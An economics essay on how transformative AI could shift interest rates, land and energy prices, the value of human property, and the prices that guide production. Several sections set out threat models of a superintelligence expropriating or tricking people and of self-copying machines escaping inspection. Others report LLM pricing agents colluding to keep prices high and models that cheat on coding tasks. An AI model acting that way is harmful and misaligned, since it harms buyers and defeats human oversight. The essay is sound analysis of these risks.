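Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), explained that every durable good has its own interest rate. In his example, 100 quarters of wheat (a quarter is an old measure of grain) cost £100 today or £107 for delivery in a year, and money earns 5% interest. £100 then grows to £105, which buys only 98 quarters for delivery in a year, so the interest rate on wheat is −2%. An investor should be indifferent between earning −2% in wheat and 5% in money, because the expected change in the price of wheat makes up the difference.

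The table shows how much the price of compute matters. The last column measures both economies in human goods, assuming that the machine economy still doubles every year when measured in compute and that the human economy grows by 3%.

| Yearly fall in the relative price of compute | Return in human goods | Years until the machine economy catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 7 |
| 28% | 44% | 14 |
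| 45% | 10% | 70 |
| 50% | 0% | Never |

The seven years in the opening example therefore depended on constant relative prices. If compute lost 45% of its value every year, the machine economy would take 70 years to catch up, even though it would contain just as many machines.

Another of Trammell and Korinek's models shows a possible cause of such a fall. In it, machines can build more machines without help, but making consumer goods also requires an input that machines can't produce. Suppose doubling the number of machines raises the output of consumer goods by only 10%. Each machine then contributes 1.1/2, or 55%, as much to consumption as before, so it loses 45% of its value. The other input in the model is human labour, which with these figures receives a constant 86% of spending on consumer goods. With transformative AI, the scarce input would more likely be land or energy, and its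 owners would receive that share.

Current prices are mixed evidence. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the price of using an AI model of a given quality falls 71% a year. At that rate, even a stock of AI capability that doubled every year would lose 42% of its value each year. But the average price buyers paid fell only 17% a year, and the H100 chip that Patel mentioned has become more expensive to rent. A return measured in hours of chip time can therefore be worth much more than the same return measured in answers from a model.

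### Two currencies and human borrowing

The same arithmetic applies if each economy has its own currency. Suppose machines use credits that each buy an hour of compute, and people use pounds that keep a steady value in human goods. One credit is worth £1 today and will be worth 55p in a year. A saver can lend £100 at 10% and get back £110, or buy 100 credits, lend them at 100% and exchange the 200 credits for £110. Credits have the higher interest rate because they are losing value against the pound, and neither loan is the better deal.

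If loans in pounds paid only 3%, people would keep borrowing pounds to buy and lend credits until interest on pounds rose or credits became more expensive. The human economy could therefore end up with an interest rate of 10% even though it grew by only 3%. Limits on exchange between the currencies, such as those Tomašev and colleagues propose, could keep the two interest rates different.

The exchange rate doesn't have to fall. If the issuer kept the value of credits steady in bread instead of compute, loans in credits would also pay 10%. The machine economy could double its compute just as quickly with a stable exchange rate.

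A human borrower would have to be careful about the currency of a loan. A company that borrows 100 credits, worth £100, and must repay 200 credits a year later will owe £110 if compute loses 45% of its value as expected, but £160 if it loses only 20%. Borrowing in pounds avoids this risk but could still be expensive. Interest on a £200,000 mortgage costs £6,000 a year at 3% and £20,000 at 10%. Savers would receive the higher rate too, so it would help people with money to lend and hurt those who needed to borrow.

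Economists disagree about whether interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that they would, because people who expect to be very rich next year have little reason to save today. People who expect to die soon have equally little reason, so a high rate could be a sign of either expectation. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* predicts one-year interest rates of 10% to 16% before the technology arrives, compared with about 3% otherwise. Its model assumes that AI labour will go to people in proportion to their wealth, so they compete to build up wealth beforehand. But Blockworks reports that Caleb Maresca, who wrote that paper, found in another that the interest rate on safe loans could fall to nearly zero while growth rose from 2% to 11%.

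Households don't yet seem to be acting on either expectation. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more*, Americans show no sign of saving more out of fear of AI, and few connect a richer economy with becoming richer themselves. Some may be spending more because AI has raised the value of their shares.

### The price of land and energy

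Higher interest rates reduce the price of land unless rents also grow faster. If rent grows at a constant rate below the interest rate, a plot is worth

price = yearly rent / (interest rate − growth of rent)

A plot that earns £10,000 a year, with rent growing by 3%, is worth £500,000 when the interest rate is 5% and about £143,000 when it is 10%. If demand from machines makes the rent grow by 9% a year, the plot is worth £1 million even at an interest rate of 10%. A field beside a large power line could become very expensive while a cottage far from any data centre lost most of its value. The cottage's owner could still live there, but selling it might no longer raise enough money to move to a city.

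Rents also depend on how readily people accept machine-made goods in place of land (see the earlier table on spending). *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows that automation raises the rent on scarce things if and only if it reduces people's real spending on automated goods. In either case, a machine economy that bought land for its own use would add to the demand for land.

Owners of compute may not collect such rents for long. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* finds that a fixed stock of compute earns a lasting rent only if its capacity limits production. If improved software let the same chips do more work than anyone needed, the rent would disappear.

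Electricity goes to whoever will pay most for it, so machines can raise bills for people who never deal with them, like the nurse in the earlier example. Such people may still be able to pay if they own part of a data centre. A weaker version of this effect has already appeared. Liberty Street Economics (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that demand from AI has raised the price of memory chips and, as a result, the price of consumer electronics.

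## Whether human property would keep its value

If machines push down wages and bid up the price of land and energy, people will need income from what they own. Owners could keep their property but have a shrinking share of total wealth because other owners' wealth grows faster, which is called dilution. They could also lose the property itself through expropriation.

### Why capital might matter more

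In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine, who also writes as L Rudolf L, argues that money will by default matter more after AGI, not less. Today, he says, machines are easy to buy but exceptional talent is not, because few people have it, buyers often can't recognise it, and the best people may care more about their own projects than about pay. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, built a working aeroplane before Samuel Langley's well-funded team did.

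AI would remove these obstacles, because anyone who could pay for the compute could run a copy of the best AI researcher. Suppose an inventor has £1 million and a rival has £100 million. Today the inventor can win by being better. If each copy of the AI costs £1 million a year, the rival can run 100 copies for a year and the inventor can run only one.

Laine concludes that people who held capital at the start of this period would keep a lasting advantage. He doubts that politics would equalize wealth, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes past large falls in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. But he doesn't predict mass poverty. He calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, the gifts would come to $500,000 for everyone on Earth after their wealth had doubled 16 times, which would take 16 years in an economy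 that doubled every year.

He worries more about power. States have looked after people partly because they needed skilled workers, and if machines did all the work, states would have less reason to do so. In the worst case that he and Luke Drago describe in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), people die out because states and companies keep putting the power of their AI ahead of human welfare.

Laine expects money to continue unless one AI system plans the whole economy, since many separate actors who trade would need prices. This is a good argument that relative prices would continue, but it doesn't show that today's savings would still buy anything. Russia still had money and prices in 1992, when people's savings became worthless.

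### Houses, shares and bonds

The form of someone's wealth could matter as much as the amount. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), call a cheap house "almost uniquely ill-suited" to benefiting from automation. Such a house doesn't help make computers or robots, and very rich people won't want to live in it. Most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people, not from the land; the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

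Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth once their debts are subtracted, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. So even if capital as a whole became far more valuable, many people would own little of the capital that gained value.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), prefers funds that hold a broad range of shares to bonds, which pay a fixed sum however fast the economy grows. If £10,000 of bonds earned 5% a year and £10,000 of shares doubled every year, after ten years the bonds would be worth about £16,300 and the shares £10.2 million. He is wary of betting on particular companies. A superintelligence could, for example, do the intellectual work that a chip designer such as Nvidia sells. He also doubts that Bitcoin's fixed supply would protect its value, because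 superintelligences could invent a better cryptocurrency.

### Why saving may still be a bad plan

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied to Laine that people like him mean something narrower by "money won't matter". They mean that saving money now to spend after AGI is a bad strategy, for several reasons:

- A command economy might replace trade.
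- People might lose control of the AI systems, or die in a war over them.
- Whoever controls the AI might redistribute wealth, either equally or to favourites. Being on good terms with the leaders of an AI project could then be worth more than savings.
- Even savings that kept their full value might add little to their owner's life, because a small sum would already buy nearly everything that person wanted.

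Kokotajlo suggested that a planet might cost what a house costs today, and that owning a whole planet would hardly be better than owning half of one. Another reader objected that more money might buy a longer life. Kokotajlo agreed that in that case having twice the money could be almost twice as good, unless the government guaranteed everyone the same lifespan.

He thought that people with political or charitable aims should spend their money now, while few others are paying to influence how AI develops. One reader made a rough estimate of the benefit. If an extra $10 billion for AI safety cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, $1 million would cut it by one in a million. The same $1 million, if saved, would be two billionths of the world's $500 trillion of wealth. Even if it had ten times that influence, because few other owners would spend theirs on the same aims, giving now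 would do about 50 times as much. The assumed cut in risk is a guess, and the result changes in proportion to it.

Laine agreed with nearly all of Kokotajlo's reply, but he thought a command economy slightly less likely and put more weight on competition between AIs, or between groups that use them. He said he had never meant to advise people to save, and that opening his essay with the phrase about money was probably a mistake. The two positions are compatible, because capital could matter enormously to whoever ended up with it even if most people's savings did not last through the transition.

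### People as the owners of machines

In the most comfortable version of this future, people live on income from machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes it in *Superintelligence* as one possible result of a "multipolar" scenario, in which no single agent takes over the world. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light, and the law protects property strongly. All income then comes from capital, so people who own some become very wealthy and the rest depend on charity or redistribution. Redistribution depends on politics, as Khosla said of abundance in general.

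Bostrom also sees a danger in sharing the income too freely. Suppose a public fund pays out £1 trillion a year equally among 10 million people, so each gets £100,000. If AIs also qualify and copy themselves fast enough to double the number of recipients every year, each recipient will get about £98 after ten years. The fund could avoid this by requiring whoever creates a new recipient to provide for it.

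This scenario assumes strong property rights, so it can't show that human property would be safe. It also doesn't show that people would keep owning most of the capital.

### How owners could fall behind

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people would lose their economic position in a competitive AI economy even if nobody broke the law. He compares them to Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years, the aristocracy had become a minor force, in many countries without violence.

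Part of the reason was that capital changed form. Land had been the main source of wealth, but factories and railways came to earn much more. Similarly, the most valuable property after transformative AI may be something that hardly anyone owns now.

Owners could try to keep up by buying a little of everything, but new companies often grow fastest before outsiders can buy shares. Some also need little outside money, just as early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory and paid for the next from its profits. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. They think AI might make it easier for small investors to buy into such companies, but don't expect the gap in returns between rich and poor investors to close.

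Millidge's next mechanism is leakage, in which some of the gains from new industries escape the owners of existing capital. Suppose three AI-run businesses each want to rent a data centre, and would earn £100 million, £80 million and £60 million a year from it. An owner of three data centres who knew this could charge each business all it earned, or £240 million in total. An owner who didn't know would have to set one price, and the best would be £60 million, which brings in £180 million and leaves £60 million with the businesses. Medieval landlords lost less this way because they knew roughly what each field would yield. New industries are much harder to predict, so more of the gains escape.

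These losses compound. If 1% of everything people own passed to AIs each time wealth turned over, people would have 37% of it left after 100 rounds. Faster growth would shorten the rounds. Millidge considers it essentially impossible for the original owners to keep their share unless they capture all the new value. But that assumes people regain nothing from the AIs. If people also regained 1% of what the AIs owned each round, for example by selling them land, each side would eventually own half.

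Ownership may not bring much control. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and a shareholder with small stakes in a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers would also think faster than human shareholders and could run businesses that no human investor understood.

The comparison with the aristocracy applies less well to humanity as a whole than to particular owners. When industrialists overtook landowners, the wealth went to other people, as it will again if human founders own the next great companies. Humanity as a whole loses wealth through these mechanisms only if AIs can keep what they earn. Millidge therefore recommends preventing the emergence of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. He sees little direct commercial reason to build them, but thinks they could arise by mistake or as companies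 gradually give their agents more freedom.

He expects most people to live much better during this change than they do now, and to keep their political power longer than their economic power. Whether people survive in the long run would depend on how fiercely AIs compete and whether AIs want the same resources as people.

### A smaller share of a larger total

An owner's share of all wealth can be diluted even if everyone earns the same return and no wealth leaks away. Suppose all capital doubles every year. A woman with £100,000 spends 5% of her wealth at the start of each year, while all other owners reinvest everything. Her wealth is multiplied by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 each year, and theirs by 2. After *n* years, her share of all wealth is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> of what it was at the start.

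| Years | Her wealth | Her share of all wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100,000 | 100% |
| 10 | £61 million | 60% |
| 20 | £38 billion | 36% |
| 50 | £8.7 million trillion | 8% |

She is far richer after 20 years, but her share is about 36% of what it was. Her share would fall this much however fast capital grew, because growth multiplies everyone's wealth equally. But if capital grew by only 3% a year, she would also be 35% poorer after 20 years.

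Her smaller share would hardly affect what she could buy from machines, but it would make it harder for her to outbid others for things in fixed supply. Even with £38 billion, she could afford only 36% as much coastal land as before if every owner put the same fraction of their wealth into it.

She could stop the decline by not letting her spending grow with her wealth. If she spent £5,000 every year instead of 5%, her share would never fall below 90% of its starting level. A billionaire could easily live like this, but someone with very little capital might have to spend all the income it produced.

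Trammell and Patel expect the owners who save most and invest for the long run to end up with nearly everything. In a conversation with Imas and Trammell, Patel added that natural selection could favour AIs or companies that want to accumulate wealth. Even if only a few did, their part of the economy would outgrow the rest. Imas replied that people usually want wealth for what it brings, such as admiration, and that rich industrialists have tended to spend theirs on things like libraries. Patel thought they did so because they were mortal, and that a person or AI that lived forever would never have to give its fortune away.

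### Why a hostile superintelligence might hold back

The dilution scenario assumes that everyone respects property. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks what would happen if a superintelligence had no regard for people and could gain by stealing from them. In his example, it wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. If a government can punish theft, and doing so costs less than tolerating it, the superintelligence will buy the zinc. Thompson then considers what else might protect human property without this threat of punishment.

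One is competition. If several superintelligences each control a territory, people can move part of their zinc production from one that takes everything to one that takes less. Let *S* be what a superintelligence gets by taking everything this year, *s* what it gets in each later year after people have left, and *T* what it gets each year by taking only enough that people stay. It will hold back if

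*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

where *δ* is how much it values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. Suppose *S* is 10, *s* is 2 and *T* is 6. The right-hand side is then 4/8, so it holds back if *δ* is at least 0.5. At 0.9, for instance, taking part is worth 60 over time and taking everything is worth 28.

A single superintelligence with no rivals may also leave people some of their property, because it depends on what they will produce in future. If it takes everything, they have little reason to make more zinc. The same formula applies, except that output now falls because people stop working rather than because they leave. Thompson compares such a superintelligence to a rational autocrat who taxes people but leaves them enough to keep them productive. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that enslaved people might still feed and educate them.

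His last case is a superintelligence that has only one chance to take anything. People can protect themselves by producing only what they need to survive, since it can't steal zinc that nobody has made. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial Africa. Let *E* be what the superintelligence gains from a purchase and *I* what it gains by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay if

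*β* ≥ *I*/*E*

where *β* is how much it values a benefit after the wait for delivery compared with the same benefit now. If *E* is 5 and *I* is 4, it pays when *β* is at least 0.8.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but a fast-growing economy gives even an immortal owner a reason to hurry. If machines can use this year's zinc to make twice as much of what they want by next year, *δ* is about 0.5, the threshold in the example. If that amount doubles every six months, *δ* is 0.25 and the superintelligence takes everything, unless zinc also becomes more valuable over time. A superintelligence that feared a rival might also act quickly.

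### If human output is worth almost nothing

Thompson's argument also requires people to produce something the superintelligence wants. He expects comparative advantage to ensure this, but it guarantees only that human work has some value, which may be less than the value of the resources people need to live. If a person's work is worth £200 a year to the superintelligence, and the land and energy that keep that person alive would be worth £1,000 a year to it, the superintelligence gains £800 a year by taking the land and energy.

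People would still own land and metal even if their work was worthless, so *S* could stay at 10 while *T* fell to 0.1 and *s* to 0. The superintelligence would then hold back only if *δ* was at least 0.99.

| What protects people | Why it works | If their output is worth almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Theft costs more than trade | It still works, but only while people are strong enough to punish |
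| Rivals to flee to | A superintelligence loses income when people leave | It loses almost nothing, and rivals gain almost nothing by taking people in |
| A monopolist's interest in future output | Taking everything reduces later income | There is almost no later income to protect |
| Trade on credit | Nobody can steal what people haven't made | The superintelligence has no reason to pay, and it can still take land |

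Thompson points out that a self-sufficient superintelligence would have little reason to steal. It might still harm people, for example through pollution, and he suggests they could pay it to stop. It's hard to see what they could pay with, though, if it wanted nothing they made. They could offer their land, but a superintelligence that wanted the land could take it. People would be safest if it wanted neither their work nor their resources, which is unlikely while they share the Earth with it.

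### Whether AIs would protect property for their own sake

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), gives a reason for AIs to respect human property even if they don't need human work. Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, not counting federal property, and the other 49 states could defeat it in a war. Assadi thinks they leave Alaska alone mainly because taking everything from Alaskans would make all property less secure. If AIs owned property under the same law as people, they would have the same reason not to take everything from people.

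A smaller human share of wealth could make expropriation less tempting, although it would also leave people less able to resist. Suppose people own 5% of all wealth and many AIs own the rest. If the AIs took the 5% and divided it in proportion to what they already had, each would become about 5.3% richer. An AI that cared only about its expected wealth would be worse off if the seizure raised its risk of losing everything later by more than 5 percentage points. If people owned only 0.1%, an increase of more than 0.1 points would be enough to deter it.

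Assadi says his argument would fail in three situations. First, a single AI that was stronger than everyone else put together would have no other AI to fear. Second, AIs that coordinated almost perfectly might not need property rights. Third, AIs might agree to protect only one another's property. *On owning galaxies* (2026), an online post, says the third is likely and adds that a superintelligence could trick people into legally signing away their property.

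Assadi expects AIs to join the economy gradually and come to rely on human law, which would make a new rule for AIs alone less attractive. He sees only a 5% to 10% chance of a sudden leap driven by AI improving its own software.

The historical evidence for Assadi's view is mixed. Some royal houses in India kept their lands under British rule until 1948. But the United States expelled the Cherokees from land it had recognised by treaty, even though many of them had taken up the kind of farming the government wanted. Assadi argues that this harmed Americans, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust them. Yet the settlers' property remained secure, so a legal system can apparently protect one group's property while taking another's.

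*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, also recommends letting AIs own property and make contracts. It argues that under current law people and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to disempower or destroy the other. Many small trades could give both sides a reason to remain peaceful. As Assadi notes, though, Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs will want to buy human labour, so their proposal has the same weakness as Thompson's argument.

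Property rights for AIs would also create the independent machine owners that Millidge wants to prevent. Such rights could make expropriation less likely but dilution more likely. The choice between the two policies depends partly on whether people could keep control of AIs that owned nothing. If they could, they would have little need to give the AIs property to secure their loyalty.

### Whether today's rules would last

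*On owning galaxies* argues that property rights always rest on power, and that a superintelligence would have no more reason to respect them than the Spanish had to respect Aztec ownership of gold. Even an AI that cared about everyone would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

In the comments on that post, Alexander agreed that nobody would keep anything if the AI was misaligned. But he thinks an aligned AI might follow a specification much like those that companies write now, which require models to serve users, obey the law and defer to the company in some matters. He doesn't expect anyone to have time to replace this approach before superintelligence arrives. Governments and companies would then carry on with very good advice, and money could remain valuable. He doubts that a chief executive could secretly make the AI obey him alone, because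 too many employees would have to cooperate.

Other commenters objected that present models still cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't fully absorbed their specifications. Alexander replied that no alignment method yet works in every situation, but that if people survive, it will be because some method eventually did, and this might be the one. His argument makes the survival of property plausible if alignment succeeds, but gives no reason to expect that alignment will succeed.

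He also thinks that futures in which present wealth decides people's place are rare. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he calls them a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and unlimited plenty. Even in those futures, he expects the poor to live well, because some of the richest people have promised to give away part of their wealth. His expectation depends on a few people keeping their promises after they no longer need anyone else's help.

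Present fortunes could also disappear even if property law survived. Alexander's essay on the end of capitalism describes several ways this could happen. An AI that followed its own moral judgement might equalize wealth, though he doubts that companies or governments would build one. Rich people could split their fortunes among thousands of children. He also finds it "pretty likely" that governments would tax wealth heavily, because voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of growth may object to immortal ones who contribute nothing.

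Suppose a government takes 5% of everyone's wealth each year and shares the proceeds equally, and everyone earns the same return and reinvests it. The gap between each person's wealth and the average, as a fraction of the average, then shrinks by 5% a year. After 20 years, someone who began with 100 times the average would have about 36 times the average, and someone who began with nothing would have 64% of the average. The tax would have to cover wealth held by AIs too, so the government would need to be strong enough to collect it from them.

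## Whether prices would still reflect what people want

People who keep their property will benefit from it only if someone produces things they want to buy. Producers learn what is scarce from prices, as Hayek argued, and today much of that information reflects what people will pay for. In an economy run by machines, prices could still coordinate mines and factories even if these produced almost nothing useful to people.

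### A company with nobody in it

Scott Alexander describes an economy like this in *Ascended Economy?*, a blog post that grew out of his review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company pursues profit, but everyone connected with it wants something besides profit. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice.

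The company then replaces these people. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, and a program takes over from the chief executive. Each change raises profits. Next, an investment fund run by an algorithm becomes the company's owner. In the end the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and no family buys a car. If every company changed in this way, the economy could build mines, roads and factories forever without serving anyone.

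The later steps are harder to explain than the earlier ones. Replacing a worker with a cheaper robot raises profits, but getting rid of paying customers does not. A fund that buys the shares must also pay the old shareholders, who can spend the money, and the fund presumably has investors of its own.

### Whether production needs human customers

Companies buy from one another, so they could keep producing even if people had no money to buy anything, contrary to a common objection. Alexander imagines one company that makes mining robots out of steel and another that uses mining robots to produce steel.

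Suppose a robot lasts one year. In a mine it produces 4 tons of steel, and in a factory it turns 4 tons of steel into 4 new robots. A robot costs £100 and a ton of steel £50. The economy begins with 100 robots, half of them in mines and half in factories. In the first year:

1. The mines produce 200 tons of steel and sell it to the factories for £10,000.
2. The factories turn the steel into 200 robots.
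3. The mines spend their £10,000 on 100 of the new robots, and the factories keep the other 100.

Both sides now have twice as many robots as before. If they carry on, there will be 102,400 robots after ten years, although nobody will have bought anything for their own use. Official statistics would show rapid growth, because they count new machines as output.

Prices keep the two sides in balance. If steel cost only £40 a ton, a robot would earn a return of 60% in a mine and 140% in a factory. Investors would move robots into factories, steel would run short, and its price would rise again.

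All the demand in this example comes from investment, so production doesn't need human customers. The loop would keep growing only if its owners always reinvested their profits, as Patel thinks natural selection might lead some AIs to do. If human owners instead sold 100 robots a year to companies that make things for people, the mines and factories would stay the same size.

Alexander doubts that anyone would create such a loop on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to people or to companies that did. He thinks a closed loop could form only by accident, though one might be enough. He also worries about long supply chains. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final customer, and each departs slightly from what the next one needs, the mine's work could end up having little to do with what the customer wants. However, companies that receive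 the wrong goods usually complain, so the errors need not add up. He doesn't expect this future, because he thinks a superintelligence would probably arrive before anyone could build an economy around it.

### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how something like Alexander's loop could arise by accident even if people owned every company. In the model, people also own a fixed supply of electricity, which machines use to make consumer goods and more machines. Each machine wears out after one round, so the economy has to keep replacing them.

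A machine's software contains a number, *h*. The machine first makes *h* copies of itself, software included, and then uses its remaining capacity to make consumer goods. Companies choose how much electricity to give a machine, but they can't change *h*.

Suppose there are 300 units of electricity, and a machine that gets *e* units produces

*f*(*e*) = 4*e* / (1 + *e*)

units of output, each of which can be a machine or a consumer good. The table shows what happens if each machine makes one copy of itself.

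| Machines | Electricity for each | Output of each | Consumer goods in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 200 |
| 300 | 1 | 2 | 300 |
| 900 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

People do best with 300 machines, and a competitive market can produce this outcome. If a machine, a consumer good and a unit of electricity each cost £1, a company pays £2 for a machine and its electricity. It then sells one new machine and one consumer good for a total of £2, so it breaks even.

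Now suppose a copying error produces a machine with *h* = 1.1. On average it makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 consumer goods, which together are also worth £2. If buyers can't tell it from a normal machine, they give it the same amount of electricity. Normal machines only replace themselves, while the faulty ones increase by 10% each round, so one faulty machine becomes about 11 after 25 rounds.

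As the faulty machines spread, the number of machines rises but the electricity supply doesn't, so each machine gets less electricity and produces less. Each machine makes its copies before it makes consumer goods, so the whole loss falls on consumer goods. The number of machines stops growing only when it reaches 900, where each has just enough electricity to replace itself. A fault of *h* = 1.01 leads to the same result more slowly.

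Normal machines can't take over again because a normal machine with a third of a unit of electricity also makes one copy and nothing else, so it has no advantage. Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers can't tell machines apart, zero consumption is the only stable equilibrium, meaning the only one that a few unusual machines can't disrupt. All markets clear in this equilibrium, and companies lose no money by continuing to operate because machines and electricity are both free.

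The result is different if buyers can see every machine's *h*, because each type can then have its own price. Suppose machines with *h* above 1 sell for nothing. A company that runs one with *h* = 1.1 gets 90p for its consumer goods and nothing for the copies, but pays £1 for electricity. It loses 10p, so it switches the machine off. The price of zero makes sense because nobody can make money with such a machine. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these keep the efficient outcome stable. But buyers have to act on what they see. If all types sold for £1, the faulty machines would spread even though everyone could identify them.

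### Why nearly perfect inspection is not enough

Real buyers would probably know something about a machine but not everything. In the last version of the model, they see a measurement, with a random error, of how many copies a machine has made. If the error is never more than 0.1, a normal machine always measures between 0.9 and 1.1. Buyers can be sure that a machine is faulty only if it measures outside this range.

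Suppose they scrap every copy that such a machine has made. The average number of copies that survive is then

*h* × (chance that the machine escapes detection)

The table assumes that small measurement errors are more common than large ones, with the likelihood falling steadily to zero at 0.1.

| *h* | Chance of detection | Surviving copies per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
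| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |

Buyers eliminate machines with large faults, but machines with small faults still spread. Halving a fault halves the advantage it gives but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so the advantage of a small enough fault always outweighs the risk of detection. With better measurement, a fault just has to be smaller to spread. Ely and Szentes therefore find that unless inspection is perfect, the only stable equilibrium is zero consumption.

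Their proof doesn't establish how long this would take. In the example, the fastest-spreading fault that escapes inspection doubles its numbers about every 140 rounds. If the measurement were ten times as accurate, doubling would take about 14,000 rounds. That might be long enough to find a remedy, unless machines went through many rounds a day.

Several changes to the assumptions would also break the result:

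- **A different kind of measurement error.** If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect a machine with *h* = 1.01 in 5% of cases. It would leave only 0.96 surviving copies, and the fault would die out.
- **Exact comparison of software.** A computer can check whether two files are identical even if nobody understands them. This would catch any copying error. It wouldn't help if machines trained new systems that were supposed to differ from them, and Ely and Szentes have AI training in mind as well as literal copying.
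- **Software that people can replace.** The model gives people no way to reinstall a good version.
- **Collective action.** Nobody who owns a little electricity can change the outcome by withholding it, but a government could cut off all the machines and start again with good ones.
- **More electricity.** If the supply grew faster than the faulty machines, there would still be capacity for consumer goods, but only while that growth lasted.

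The model is therefore weak evidence that human consumption will fall to zero. It is better evidence that competition doesn't remove a fault if the faulty product looks as profitable as a good one.

### Programs that shop for people

Ely and Szentes assume that people know what they want and buy it themselves. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider what happens if AI agents do the shopping instead. Nobody can specify their preferences for every possible purchase, so an agent will sometimes buy the wrong goods for its user. If many agents make such mistakes, prices may also stop reflecting what people want.

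The second kind of harm doesn't arise if the market is large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose a million households would each like to spend £50 a month on coffee and £50 on tea. Each household's agent spends £10 too much or too little on coffee, at random. Every household gets the wrong mixture, but total spending on coffee will typically differ from the correct £50 million by only about £10,000, or 0.02%, which coffee growers will hardly notice.

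Mistakes don't cancel out if the agents share a bias. Suppose they all run on the same model, which overestimates how much people like coffee, so each spends £60 on coffee and £40 on tea instead of £50 on each. If a kilogram of either used to cost £1 and supply hasn't yet changed, coffee now costs £1.20 and tea 80p. Farmers will start to replace tea with coffee although people like both equally. People who do their own shopping also have to pay more for coffee.

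Somebody could create such a bias deliberately. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a finding by Affonso that online platforms and sellers can learn, without any agreement between them, to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents at buyers' expense. If most people used one of a few models, a seller who found a weakness in one could use it on millions of customers at once.

Buyers can sometimes benefit when their agents' choices differ from their wishes. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which an AI adviser biases its recommendations to make a monopolist charge less. For example, if agents refused to recommend a £10 product until it cost £8, the seller might cut the price, and buyers could gain more than they lost from the occasional bad recommendation. In an earlier version of the chapter, Hadfield and Koh warn that problems with AI buyers could be worse if AI also handled production, as in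 Ely and Szentes's model.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Sellers could distort prices too. If several companies let AI agents set their prices, the agents might keep prices above the competitive level without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this "autonomous algorithmic collusion".

The latest evidence comes from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026). Lee simulated markets with four sellers, each run by a language model. The models saw the last 20 rounds of prices and were told to maximise long-run profit. They couldn't communicate, and the instructions didn't mention cooperation. Each product cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would charge 1.33, and a monopolist who owned all four products would charge 2.05.

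Keeping prices high is hard in this market because a seller can gain by undercutting the others. If all four sellers charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 a round. A seller who cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34, while the others' profits fall to 0.08. Even so, markets with four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, and markets with four Gemini agents captured 72%. DeepSeek agents captured 24%. GPT agents captured none, because they set prices higher than a monopolist would and lost too many customers.

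Mixing different models in a market didn't reliably help buyers. Markets that included Gemini agents tended to be more collusive than the single-model markets Lee compared them with, while those that included Claude agents tended to be less collusive. Only markets with one agent of each kind were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini agents tended to raise the price, but DeepSeek and Claude agents then undercut them slightly and earned more. A law that punished whoever raised the price first might therefore miss the sellers who gained most.

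Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, so stronger models might behave differently. The number of sellers and what they know also matter. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two similar agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% if one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% if one saw less data about its competitor's past prices. It was 36% with three sellers and 3% with five.

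*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests a market in which every seller offers the same product and the cheapest gets all the customers. Prices should fall almost to cost, but agents that saw their competitors' full price history could still keep them high. Prices moved towards competitive levels when agents periodically received a summary of their own results. A regulator would therefore need to know what information an agent receives, as well as which model it uses.

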